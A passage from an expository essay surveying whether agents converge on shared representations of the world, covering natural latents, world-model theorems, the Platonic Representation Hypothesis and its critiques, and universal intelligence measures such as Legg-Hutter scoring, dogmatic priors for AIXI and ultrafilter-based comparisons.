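In the thermometer example, Bob might store the temperature in Fahrenheit, the complete readings of one group, or the temperature together with the humidity. Any of these determines Alice's temperature, at least approximately. With five thermometers in each group, the theorem implies that Bob's latent leaves at most about 0.09 bits of uncertainty about Alice's temperature. The theorem doesn't guarantee the reverse, so Alice may not be able to recover Bob's humidity from her temperature.

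Wentworth and Lorell calculate a similar bound for a coin of unknown bias. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem implies that the bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

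Suppose an agent sees only *X₁*, and its payoff depends only on its action and *X₂*. Because a natural latent mediates between *X₁* and *X₂*, it contains everything in *X₁* that bears on *X₂*. By Blackwell's reasoning, the agent can then replace *X₁* with the latent and lose nothing, whatever its actions and payoffs are. So natural latents give a standard of usefulness that holds for every task concerning a part of the world the agent isn't currently observing. This includes much of planning and prediction, but not tasks that depend on the details of *X₁* itself, such as finding out which thermometer is faulty.

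### Preferences and lossy models

The theorem applies to Alice and Bob only if they have at least two observations in common and make identical predictions about them, though they can disagree about other things. A bee and a person looking at a flower may not meet this condition, because the bee observes some things that the person can't. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. If Bob stores his readings in encrypted form, Alice's temperature is still a function of what he stores, but that function may be too hard for anyone to compute. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the related difficulty that people who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

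Another objection is that agents with limited memory can't always store a latent that mediates. They need a lossy model, which leaves out some of the information. What an agent can acceptably leave out depends on how much it minds each kind of mistake.

Suppose the outdoor temperature is equally likely to be −5, 5, 15 or 25 degrees, and there are enough thermometers to make it a natural latent. A gardener and a shopkeeper each have room for only two categories. The gardener covers her seedlings when there is frost, so she separates −5 from the rest. The shopkeeper orders extra ice cream in hot weather, so he separates 25 from the rest. Neither grouping mediates, because on a day without frost, for example, one set of thermometers still helps to predict the other. The theorem therefore covers neither agent and gives no reason to expect them to agree.

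If we ignored preferences and chose the two categories that come closest to mediating, both the gardener and the shopkeeper would do worse than with their own groupings. Their groupings each fall short of mediating by about 1.19 bits, while dividing the scale in the middle falls short by only 1 bit. But with the middle division, the gardener would be wrong about frost on a quarter of days, and the shopkeeper would be wrong about heat just as often.

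Wentworth and Lorell have a reply for agents with limited capacity. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so they expect systems that predict some observations from others through a narrow channel to use natural latents as intermediate steps. It is also the largest variable that is redundant, so they expect systems that must not rely on any single input to track it. They offer this as an intuition, not a theorem, and it doesn't help when the channel is too narrow even for the natural latent. It still has some force in the example, where the gardener and the shopkeeper keep different facts about the temperature but neither records which thermometers were wrong. The structure of the world rules out most of what they might have remembered, and their preferences determine which of the remaining facts they keep.

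### Competence and world models

An agent with enough different goals might have no such choice. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*, for an environment with a finite number of states where the agent can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities *P(s′|s, a)*, the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the workshop and then pressing a button, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most *δ* if, for every goal of depth at most *n*, its chance of success is at least *1 − δ* times the best possible chance.

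Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can watch this agent choose can work out the transition probabilities, with an error of at most

*√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))*

Suppose a lift comes 30% of the time when a robot presses the button. We give the robot a goal with two options. It can turn left first and succeed if the lift comes at most *k* times in the next ten presses, or turn right first and succeed if the lift comes more than *k* times. When *k* is 2, turning left succeeds 38% of the time and turning right 62%, so a competent robot turns right. When *k* is 3, turning left succeeds 65% of the time, so the robot turns left. We can tell from where it switches that the lift comes about three times in ten, without looking inside the robot or having it state a probability.

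The estimates are more accurate when the agent can achieve longer goals. For a transition with probability 0.3 and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the bound on the error is about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.02 for goals of depth 1,001. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals.

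This is a strong argument for convergence among agents that meet the premise. If two agents are competent at enough goals in the same environment, we can extract approximately the same world model from both, however they were built. Their models can differ by a large factor only for rare transitions. But this conclusion depends heavily on the premise. The goals in the proof cover every transition, so an agent that can achieve them all is close to the case in the previous section where the task ecology contains every possible task. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action can act optimally without knowing any of the transition probabilities. A tick that drops when it smells butyric acid has few goals, so the theorem doesn't imply that it shares a world model with a person.

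Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the state fully. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption and allows the agent to choose its actions at random. The theorem still holds for failure rates below one half, although the bound is looser. It applies even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has done so. In his proof, the agent needs to know the probabilities only for its first move. After that it acts at random, which is good enough only because it has unlimited time.

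The conclusion no longer follows if we state the goals in terms of what the agent observes. Cifuentes notes that an agent can then be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and leaves open which transitions it would have to know. This case is more relevant to comparing a bee with a person, because each can tell whether it has succeeded only through its own senses. We can use the theorem to conclude that they share a world model only if we first specify the same states and goals for both.

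Even agents that meet the premise need only have the same information, and they may store it in any form. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove a world model is present in the agent's choices but do not show how the agent uses it. Experiments are needed to find out whether different systems also arrive at similar internal codes.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that different agents come to represent the world alike. It studies neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many internal weights, and argues that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text are like different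 shadows of the same events, and Huh and colleagues think that networks trained on either will increasingly recover the events behind them.

A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Two networks may use different numbers of dimensions, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network places close together. For each input *i*, they find its *k* nearest neighbours in network *A* and in network *B*, and calculate the average overlap:

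*score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k*

If one network places a photograph of a beagle closest to a labrador, a terrier and a wolf, and another places it closest to a labrador, a terrier and a cat, the overlap for that photograph is 2/3.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision networks with different designs, training data and objectives. Those that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks had more similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. The paper then compared vision networks with language models, giving the vision networks pictures from Wikipedia and the language models only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision network. Language models that matched a vision network more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

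Huh and colleagues offer an explanation that resembles the argument from many tasks. Fewer representations are good enough for a large set of tasks than for a small one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities. They add that if an optimal representation exists, larger networks are more likely to reach it. The first argument is sound but limited, because two networks that learn different additional tasks may end up with different representations. The second assumes that the same representation is optimal for both networks, which is the point in dispute.

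Neighbour overlap also doesn't measure which distinctions a representation keeps. Of the two full-information codes for the four-state world, one stores the two digits, and the other stores the first digit and whether the digits differ. If we plot each code's states at the corners of a square, every state has two nearest neighbours. The neighbours of 00 are 01 and 10 in the first code, and 01 and 11 in the second. The overlap is 1/2 for all four states. Picking two neighbours at random from the other three states would give 2/3 on average, so two codes with identical information score lower than chance. Convergence in neighbour overlap is therefore stronger evidence about the format of a representation, which matters to agents with limited computing power, than about the information in it.

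### Corrections for chance and scale

The agreement expected by chance turned out to matter a great deal. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways that larger networks can appear more similar even if they have nothing in common.

The first involves width, the number of dimensions in which a network represents an input. Many researchers use global measures, such as centred kernel alignment, which compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs. These measures should score unrelated representations near zero, but the score is positive and grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of inputs. Wider networks therefore look more alike on the same test data. Neighbour overlap is much less affected, because its chance level for *k* neighbours and *n* inputs is *k/(n − 1)*, whatever the width. With ten neighbours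 and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.01.

The second involves depth. A network processes an input in a series of layers, and nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144 chance scores.

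Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by randomly shuffling which caption goes with which picture and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They count as similarity only the part of the real score that exceeds nearly all of the shuffled scores. After this correction, the convergence that earlier researchers had found with global measures largely disappeared. Neighbour overlap between vision and language models remained significant, but the distances between neighbours did not agree. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close to which.

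Later work disagrees about how to interpret this difference. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in two ways. The local measure compares the identity of neighbours within a small region, while the global measure compares numerical similarities across the whole space. The weak global result might therefore come from comparing numerical similarities rather than from covering the whole space. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange the criteria for agreement in a lattice, from weak to strong. The original hypothesis claims agreement at the top of the lattice, but the evidence for it came from neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

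Even the surviving agreement may depend on how closely packed the test data are. In an example from Koepke (2026), if a sample contains only a few cars, both a vision network and a language model will match a car with another car as its nearest neighbour. In a much larger sample, the vision network finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car in any pose. Each network's neighbours have improved by its own standard, but the two networks no longer agree. On this account, the networks share broad categories but not the finer distinctions within them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the related point that alignment depends on the test data as well as on the networks, and notes that researchers do not yet agree on what the shared "Platonic" representation would be.

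### Agents with different sensors and bodies

The experiments compare networks using matched inputs, such as a picture and its caption. Agents with different bodies may have no naturally matched inputs, and they may not observe the same features of an object. Huh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so different sensors may never lead to identical representations.

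Mastrogiovanni goes further and argues that equality between the representations of such agents is not generally meaningful. In his hand-off example, it makes no sense to ask whether observer A's distance and speed equal observer B's time. The agents can compare only a common quantity, such as the predicted clock time, and the right one depends on what they are doing together.

Neighbour overlap has the same problem. Observers A and B could have a low overlap and still time a hand-off perfectly, because B places objects close together if they will arrive at the same moment, even when A places them far apart.

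Mastrogiovanni replaces equality with a condition that depends on the task. The agents learn enough by comparing their predictions if the task doesn't require any distinction they still can't make. This condition has the same form as ecological veridicality, but it applies to the relation between two agents' representations instead of to one agent's categories. An alignment that makes more distinctions than the task requires is "over-refined", though the extra distinctions may help with another task.

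Success can require even less than this condition. Suppose both observers must act within 0.5 seconds of the object's arrival, and their predictions differ by at most 0.2 seconds. A signal showing only that A's prediction is within 0.3 seconds of the arrival guarantees that both succeed, although neither learns the exact size of its error.

The theory covers two agents and one fixed task, and it assumes someone has already found the conversion into a common quantity. Mastrogiovanni notes that a wider family of tasks may require the agents to resolve more of their differences, which agrees with the argument from many goals. He also warns that with three or more agents, every pair may be able to cooperate even though the whole group cannot.

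### Shared training as an explanation

The remaining agreement between neural networks still needs an explanation. It could mean that the world has a preferred description, but it could also come from the many other things the networks share. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose the tests, and many of the networks learn from similar data with similar methods. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier researchers attributed convergence partly to shared training data and objectives, and say their own analysis does not contradict this.

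One of Huh and colleagues' results supports the view that tasks matter. They found that the representations in CLIP, a family of vision networks trained with captions, agreed especially closely with those in language models. The agreement fell when CLIP networks were trained further to sort images into a fixed set of categories. The narrower task moved the networks away from a more widely shared representation they had already learned, even though the world had not changed.

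*The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* raises a philosophical objection to the same inference. Two networks can have similar internal structures without representing the same thing, so we need a further criterion for what each structure represents. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis would require analysing how the networks use their representations in tasks.

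Agents with the same inputs can represent the world alike and all miss the same information. A colour photograph records red, green and blue light but no ultraviolet. Two red flowers that differ only in ultraviolet look the same in such a photograph, so every network trained on these photographs will fail to distinguish them. All 78 vision networks could match perfectly in how they represent these flowers, and a bee that used their representation still could not sort the flowers by pollinator.

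Convergence would be better evidence for a shared standard if it appeared among agents that differ in their sensors, data and goals. Comparing vision networks with language models is only a small step in this direction, because captions contain what people thought was worth telling others about a picture.

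## Universal measures of intelligence and their dependence on a description language

Even if agents never come to represent the world in the same way, we may still be able to rank them by what they achieve. IQ tests do this for people, but only relative to one another. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale that would also cover dogs, flies and robots. They started with an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed each part mathematically.

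### The Legg-Hutter formula

The Legg-Hutter intelligence of an agent *π* is

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E*

- *E* is the set of environments that a program can describe. The program has to give the probability of each percept, so an environment can still involve chance, as the game with two coins does.
- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment *μ*.
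- *K(μ)* is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program, and the scorer has to choose which one.
- *2^(−K(μ))* is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of program length halves it.

Agents can earn reward at different times, so which one has the higher total can depend on when the rewards are added up. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 per round, and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. To avoid deciding how much later rewards should count, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines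 how much reward is available and when.

The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter base them on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard this preference for simple patterns as part of intelligence, so they give more weight to simple environments, where it helps an agent do well.

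The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue fails at everything else. A basic learning program that records which action has earned the most after each observation scores higher because it can exploit patterns in many environments. A program that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still. For example, it climbs a playground slide for the large reward on the way down, while a program that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom for a small reward.

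AIXI is an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier. It considers every computable environment, weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. If AIXI and the formula use the same machine to define simplicity, AIXI gets the highest possible score, because it maximizes exactly what the formula measures. No computer can run AIXI, partly because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

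### Why the agent's own representation does not matter

In the formula, the agent is only a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of percepts and actions. Two agents with the same rule get the same score, whatever happens inside them. The Celsius and Fahrenheit thermostats therefore get the same score if they switch the heating on and off at the same moments. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside.

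The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle objected to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, because it judges intelligence by behavior alone. A machine could in principle pass by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Leike and Hutter show that an agent can similarly achieve a Legg-Hutter intelligence almost as high as AIXI's by storing what AIXI would do in the first *k* rounds and acting arbitrarily after that, if *k* is large enough. This is a problem for anyone who thinks intelligence requires a particular kind of thinking, but the lack of such a requirement is an advantage when comparing agents that are built differently.

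The lack of a universal standard therefore seems to do no harm where the agents' own representations are concerned. Like the scorer in the four-state game, we can compare agents by what they do, without deciding whose representation is better. If an agent merges two states that require different actions, it earns less reward, and its score falls whether or not we know why. This argument holds for the agents' representations, but the scorer also has to represent the environments, and the argument does not cover that representation.

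### How the scorer represents the environments

The formula assumes that all agents share one list of percepts and one list of actions. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the percepts are "cold", "warm" and "hot", each with a reward. To test a bee, someone would have to turn these symbols into colours or scents, and the bee's score might depend on the choice. Legg and Hutter know of this problem from animal research, where rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. They wonder whether people would score below some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for its own sense organs. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, add that the model assumes a clear boundary between agent and environment, which already determines how the two can interact.

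An agent's score can depend on whether its preferred format is easy to describe on the scorer's machine, even though the set of all computable environments contains every format. For any environment that sends the symbols 0 and 1, there is another that is identical except that it swaps them. An agent that can read only one format will therefore do well in some environments and badly in their counterparts, but the two versions need not have equal weight. If converting one format to the other takes five bits of program, the weights can differ by a factor of up to 32.

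The four-state world shows how much the choice of description language can matter. Suppose an environment shows the agent both digits, tells it which one to name and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. One agent registers only the first digit and another only the second. Each is always right about the digit it registers and right half the time about the other. In one programming language, the instruction for reading the first item of a pair is very short, so the first-digit task takes 3 bits to describe and the second-digit task takes 5 (bit counts invented to keep the arithmetic simple). Their weights are then 1/8 and 1/32. A second language stores pairs in reverse order, which swaps the weights.

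| Agent | First digit | Second digit | Score in the first language | Score in the second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers the first digit | 1 | 1/2 | 9/64 | 6/64 |
| Registers the second digit | 1/2 | 1 | 6/64 | 9/64 |
| Registers both digits | 1 | 1 | 10/64 | 10/64 |

For example, the first agent's score in the first language is 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 1/2 = 9/64. Swapping the weights reverses the order of the first two agents, although neither has changed its behaviour. The gap between their scores is half the difference between the two weights, so even a one-bit difference in program length decides which agent ranks higher. Adding the task of saying whether the digits differ would not change this gap, because both agents get it right half the time.

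We have already seen that the weights given to tasks can determine which of two representations is better on average. Here the weights follow from the description language, so choosing a language has the same effect as choosing the weights directly, though the choice of language is easier to overlook.

Legg and Hutter argue that their measure avoids cultural bias because it rests on computation, and all the models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things. But programs for the same task can differ in length from one model to another, and the measure's weights depend on that length. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can therefore change with the choice of machine, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. The agent that registers both digits ranks first in both languages, which gives this expectation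 some support.

### The invariance theorem

Mathematicians usually worry little about which universal machine they use, because of the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines *U* and *U′*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

*|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c*

The reason is that each machine can run the other's programs through a translator whose length does not depend on *x*. If the translator takes 1,000 bits and the shortest description of a large file takes a billion, changing the machine makes almost no difference to how far we can compress the file. The theorem also applies to prediction. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence using every program that could have produced it, giving shorter programs more weight. If some program generates the sequence with certainty, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity.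 A different machine can therefore add only a limited number of errors, however long the sequence is.

Leike and Hutter point out that no such theorem is known for AIXI, and their results rule one out. Part of the difficulty is that program length appears in the exponent, so a constant number of extra bits changes a weight by a constant factor. Ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. The change in length can also differ between environments, as long as it stays within the limit. In the four-state example, a change of two bits in each direction was enough to reverse the ranking.

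The rest of the difficulty arises because agents act. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it can correct its mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of what it does. Someone convinced that a certain mushroom is deadly will never eat it, and so will never find out that it is harmless. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn what rewards other actions would have earned.

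### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter use this weakness to make AIXI follow almost any policy they like. A prior is the probability that an agent gives to each environment before it has any evidence, and a universal prior gives every computable environment a probability above zero. Each universal machine yields such a prior through its program lengths. With rewards scaled so that the best possible total is 1, the construction is as follows:

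1. Choose a policy that a program can carry out, such as always answering 0, and a small number *ε*.
2. Define a trap environment. As long as the agent follows the policy, the trap behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all computable environments. As soon as the agent departs from the policy, the trap gives it a reward of 0 forever.
3. Give the trap a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of *ε*/2. Every computable environment keeps some weight, so this is still a universal prior.
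4. While AIXI follows the policy, the trap and the ordinary mixture predict the same percepts. No evidence can therefore change AIXI's confidence in the trap, which stays at *1/(1 + ε)*.
5. If AIXI departs from the policy, it expects 0 in the trap and at most 1 otherwise. Its expected reward is at most *ε/(1 + ε)*, which is less than *ε*. It therefore keeps to the policy as long as the policy promises more than *ε*.

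With *ε* = 0.01, AIXI is about 99% sure it is in the trap, and it will accept a policy with an expected reward of 0.02 even if another action would actually earn 1. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because fear of "hell" makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

Suppose this AIXI repeatedly has to name the first digit in the four-state world, and its prior is dogmatic about always answering 0. AIXI sees both digits and can learn exactly when 0 will be right, but it still answers 0 every time, so it is right only half the time. An agent with just two categories and without that prior could be right every time. AIXI fails here because of its prior, not because it lacks distinctions.

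Leike and Hutter show that if we keep the Legg-Hutter intelligence measure fixed but give AIXI a prior that is dogmatic about a terrible policy, AIXI can score as close to the minimum as we like. So "AIXI" names a family of agents, one for each universal prior, and some of them are very bad by the standards of others.

We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0 forever if an agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and a reward of 1 forever otherwise. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Conversely, any policy that a program can carry out, even doing nothing, scores almost as high as the best agent under some universal prior. If the prior is dogmatic about doing nothing, the best agent does nothing until the remaining rewards barely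 affect its score, so an agent that never does anything scores almost as high.

For agents that act for a fixed number of rounds, Leike and Hutter also construct a machine on which every agent gets the same score. Each program for this machine starts with a string of bits that determines in which rounds to flip the agent's action. All the strings are equally long, so each environment that rewards an action has an equally weighted counterpart that rewards the opposite action. In the four-state world, this is like giving equal weight to a task that rewards naming the first digit correctly and one that rewards getting it wrong, without telling the agent which task it faces. Every agent then averages 1/2, no matter which states it can distinguish.

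These machines are artificial, and Leike and Hutter themselves say we should regard them as unnatural. But their existence proves that requiring a machine to be universal does not rule out absurd rankings. The smaller reversal between the two agents that each register one digit did not require a machine built to produce it.

### Pareto optimality

The agent that registers both digits did at least as well as the other two on each task, so it ranked above them in both languages. We could avoid weights altogether by ranking one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent ranks above it in this sense. Like the Blackwell order, this comparison would leave many pairs unranked, but the rankings it did give would hold in any description language. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal for any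 universal prior.

Leike and Hutter prove that the same is true of every policy. If a rival earns more than a given policy in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. We can define an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and 0 forever if it does not. The given policy does better there, so the rival cannot rank above it. The new environment is computable because its program has to store only one history and one action. The class of all computable environments therefore contains such an environment for every policy and every rival that beats it somewhere, even if the policy is to always answer 0.

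The agent that registers both digits therefore no longer ranks above the others once we admit every environment, because some environments penalize the answers it gives. Blackwell's theorem avoids this result by comparing signals, assuming that each is used as well as possible for a known task. An agent with a more detailed signal can always ignore the extra detail. A policy, by contrast, is a fixed set of responses, and there is always an environment in which some of them are wrong.

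Weinbaum and Veitas reach a similar conclusion informally. They argue that a "universal goal" covering all particular goals is absurd, because any actions that achieve part of it will work against another part. To rank agents, we have to give some environments or goals priority over others.

### Natural machines and restricted environments

The most direct reply is to look for a universal machine natural enough for everyone to accept. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's own complexity, for example by the number of states and symbols it uses. Leike and Hutter describe a more ambitious attempt by Markus Müller, who considered how likely each machine is to simulate each of the others, based on the lengths of their translators. If these probabilities had settled into a stable distribution, they would have given a way to weight the machines, but no such distribution exists. In 2015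 Leike and Hutter saw no prospect of a solution to the problem of choosing a machine.

Another option is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a reference machine. This limits how extreme a prior can be, but only loosely. Leike and Hutter estimate that the machine for a dogmatic prior with *ε* = 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. In the other direction, the translator has to describe the policy, which takes few bits if the policy is to do nothing. They also note that we would still have to choose the reference machine.

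It may be easier to choose test questions for which the machine makes little difference. *Universal Intelligence* describes the C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo designed around sequences such as "a, d, g, j", where the next letter is m. Each question has one explanation that is much simpler than any other, so a moderate change of machine should leave the correct answer the same. Researchers have tested people with it, with reasonable results. But it covers only predicting and completing sequences, where the agent's answers do not affect what comes next. Someone also has to choose the alphabet, and an agent that doesn't know the order of the letters will find no pattern.

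We could also restrict the environments to ones where no mistake is permanent, because the dogmatic prior works by making the agent expect a permanent punishment. Leike and Hutter mention an important class of such environments, ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the full state and can always recover from its earlier actions. A Bayesian agent like AIXI that looks far enough ahead eventually does as well as possible in these environments, whatever its prior. In prediction tasks, an agent that cares only about the next reward is also immune to the dogmatic prior, because it ignores any later punishment.

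These results show that some agents learn well in the long run, but they don't provide a way to rank any two agents. The first-digit and second-digit tasks contained no trap, yet the order of the two agents still depended on the weights. Restricting the class also requires someone to choose which tasks it includes. A list of only first-digit tasks would settle the order, but only because we had already decided that the second digit doesn't matter.

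Another standard for single agents, weak asymptotic optimality, doesn't depend on the machine. It requires the average gap between the agent's expected reward and the most it could still achieve to shrink to zero. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that meets this standard in every computable environment by adding extra exploration to AIXI. Leike and Hutter doubt that it is a good standard. The gap depends on what is still achievable, so an agent can close it by entering an inescapable trap where every action earns nothing. Lattimore's agent also has to take exploratory actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely damaging.

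### Environments as voters

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) proposes a way to compare agents without using program lengths. He objects that the Legg-Hutter score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits, although almost all environments are more complex. He instead treats the comparison as an election, in which each environment counts as one vote for the agent that earns more reward there, or for a tie. He ignores the size of the difference because, for any environment, there is another that is identical except that it multiplies all rewards by 10,000.

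The difficulty is how to count the votes. Kenneth Arrow proved that with finitely many voters and at least three options, only a dictatorship satisfies two modest conditions. If every voter prefers one option to another, the group must too, and the group's preference between two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two. With infinitely many voters, other solutions exist. They use an ultrafilter, which is a list of the sets of voters that count as winning blocs. It must follow these rules:

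- The empty set is not a winning bloc.
- Adding voters to a winning bloc gives another winning bloc.
- The voters that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.
- For every set of voters, either the set or the rest of the voters is a winning bloc.

If no single environment is a winning bloc, the ultrafilter is "free" and there is no dictator. Alexander proves that, for any list of environments and any ultrafilter, either one of two agents beats the other or they tie, and that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C.

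The result can still depend on the choice of ultrafilter. In an infinite list of environments that alternates between first-digit and second-digit tasks of increasing length, the agent that registers the first digit wins all the even-numbered votes, and the agent that registers the second wins all the odd-numbered ones. Under the rules above, either the even or the odd environments form a winning bloc, but not both. Some free ultrafilters therefore rank the first agent higher, and others rank the second higher.

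The method can also fail to reward real ability. Suppose a third agent checks which digit it has to name, then acts like whichever of the two agents is better at that task. It is always right, but if the even-numbered environments form a winning bloc, it only ties with the agent that registers the first digit, because the two earn the same in all of those environments. With the Legg-Hutter formula, the third agent would rank above both others in either language. Alexander proves in general that an agent that combines two others in this way always ties with one of them.

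In exchange, he gets theorems that hold for every list and every ultrafilter. For example, suppose a team acts as one member if the first observation is even and as the other if it is odd. Replacing both members with more intelligent agents always makes the team more intelligent. He says his comparisons are not useful for calculations, since mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can exhibit one. He treats the choice of environments and ultrafilter as an advantage, because different choices may measure different types of intelligence. A list of games against chess programs, for example, would measure skill at chess.

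### Comparing agents by what they know

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) gives a measure that does not require agents to share percepts and actions. Its agents neither perceive nor act. Each lists facts forever, and everything it claims to know is true. Alexander ranks them by the ordinals they can recognise. Ordinals continue the counting numbers into the infinite. The ordinal *ω* comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers, and is followed by *ω* + 1, *ω* + 2 and so on.

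Computer programs can name many of these ordinals. A program that prints nothing names 0. If a program prints only programs that name ordinals, it names the smallest ordinal larger than all of theirs. So a program that prints the program for 0 names 1, and one that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names *ω*. Naming ever larger ordinals requires noticing a pattern and finding a way to go beyond it, which Alexander regards as a core part of intelligence.

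An agent's level is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which it recognises a program. If it recognises programs for all the finite ordinals but no others, its level is *ω*. If it also recognises a program for *ω*, its level is *ω* + 1.

The measure does not depend on the language or method an agent uses to reason. One agent might prove that a program names an ordinal, while another might accept it because a trusted mathematics professor said so. But both have to state their results in the same formal language, with the same numbering of programs.

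Alexander also proves that if agent A knows agent B's code and knows that B is truthful, A has a higher level than B, no matter how differently they reason. A can write a program that prints every program B recognises as naming an ordinal. Because A knows that B is truthful, it also knows that this new program names an ordinal larger than any B recognises.

The measure's drawback is that it tests only one skill. A bee, a frog and a tick know no programs for ordinals, so all three have level 0, however well they do in their surroundings. Alexander accepts that there is probably no single true ranking of agents by intelligence, and compares his measure to an IQ score, which gives a ranking anyway.

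### Measuring intelligence without a reward signal

The Legg-Hutter formula scores an agent only on the reward its environment sends. An agent that wants to make paperclips would score badly in an environment that rewards making staples, however skilfully it made paperclips. One could instead measure how well agents achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are intermediate goals that help with almost any final goal, such as acquiring energy. A paperclip maker and an equally capable staple maker should then get similar scores, because both need energy and materials.

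This removes the need to choose a reward, but someone still has to decide which intermediate aims count and how much. One agent may acquire more energy and another more knowledge. An agent that wants quick results may acquire little of either and still get what it wants. Even a capable agent can be unlucky in one environment, so we would also have to average over many environments and decide how to weight them.

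The scorer's description of the world also determines what looks like a resource. An observer who knew nothing about nuclear physics would think an agent collecting uranium was wasting its time on a heavy metal, while a physicist would see that it was acquiring energy.

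## What happens to test results when the input format changes

An agent may do badly on a test because of the format rather than the task. Researchers can check for this by changing the format while keeping the task the same, or by giving the same task to very different agents.

Changing the input format can change agents' scores, and it can also change which agent scores higher. Suppose agents A and B play the four-state game and have to name the first digit. When the digits appear on a screen, A is right 90% of the time and B 80%. When someone reads the digits aloud, A drops to 60% and B to 50%, so A is still ahead. If B had dropped only to 70%, B would be ahead.

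Write *a₁* and *b₁* for the scores in the first format and *a₂* and *b₂* for the scores in the second. If A leads in the first format, the order reverses when

*(a₁ − a₂) − (b₁ − b₂) > a₁ − b₁*

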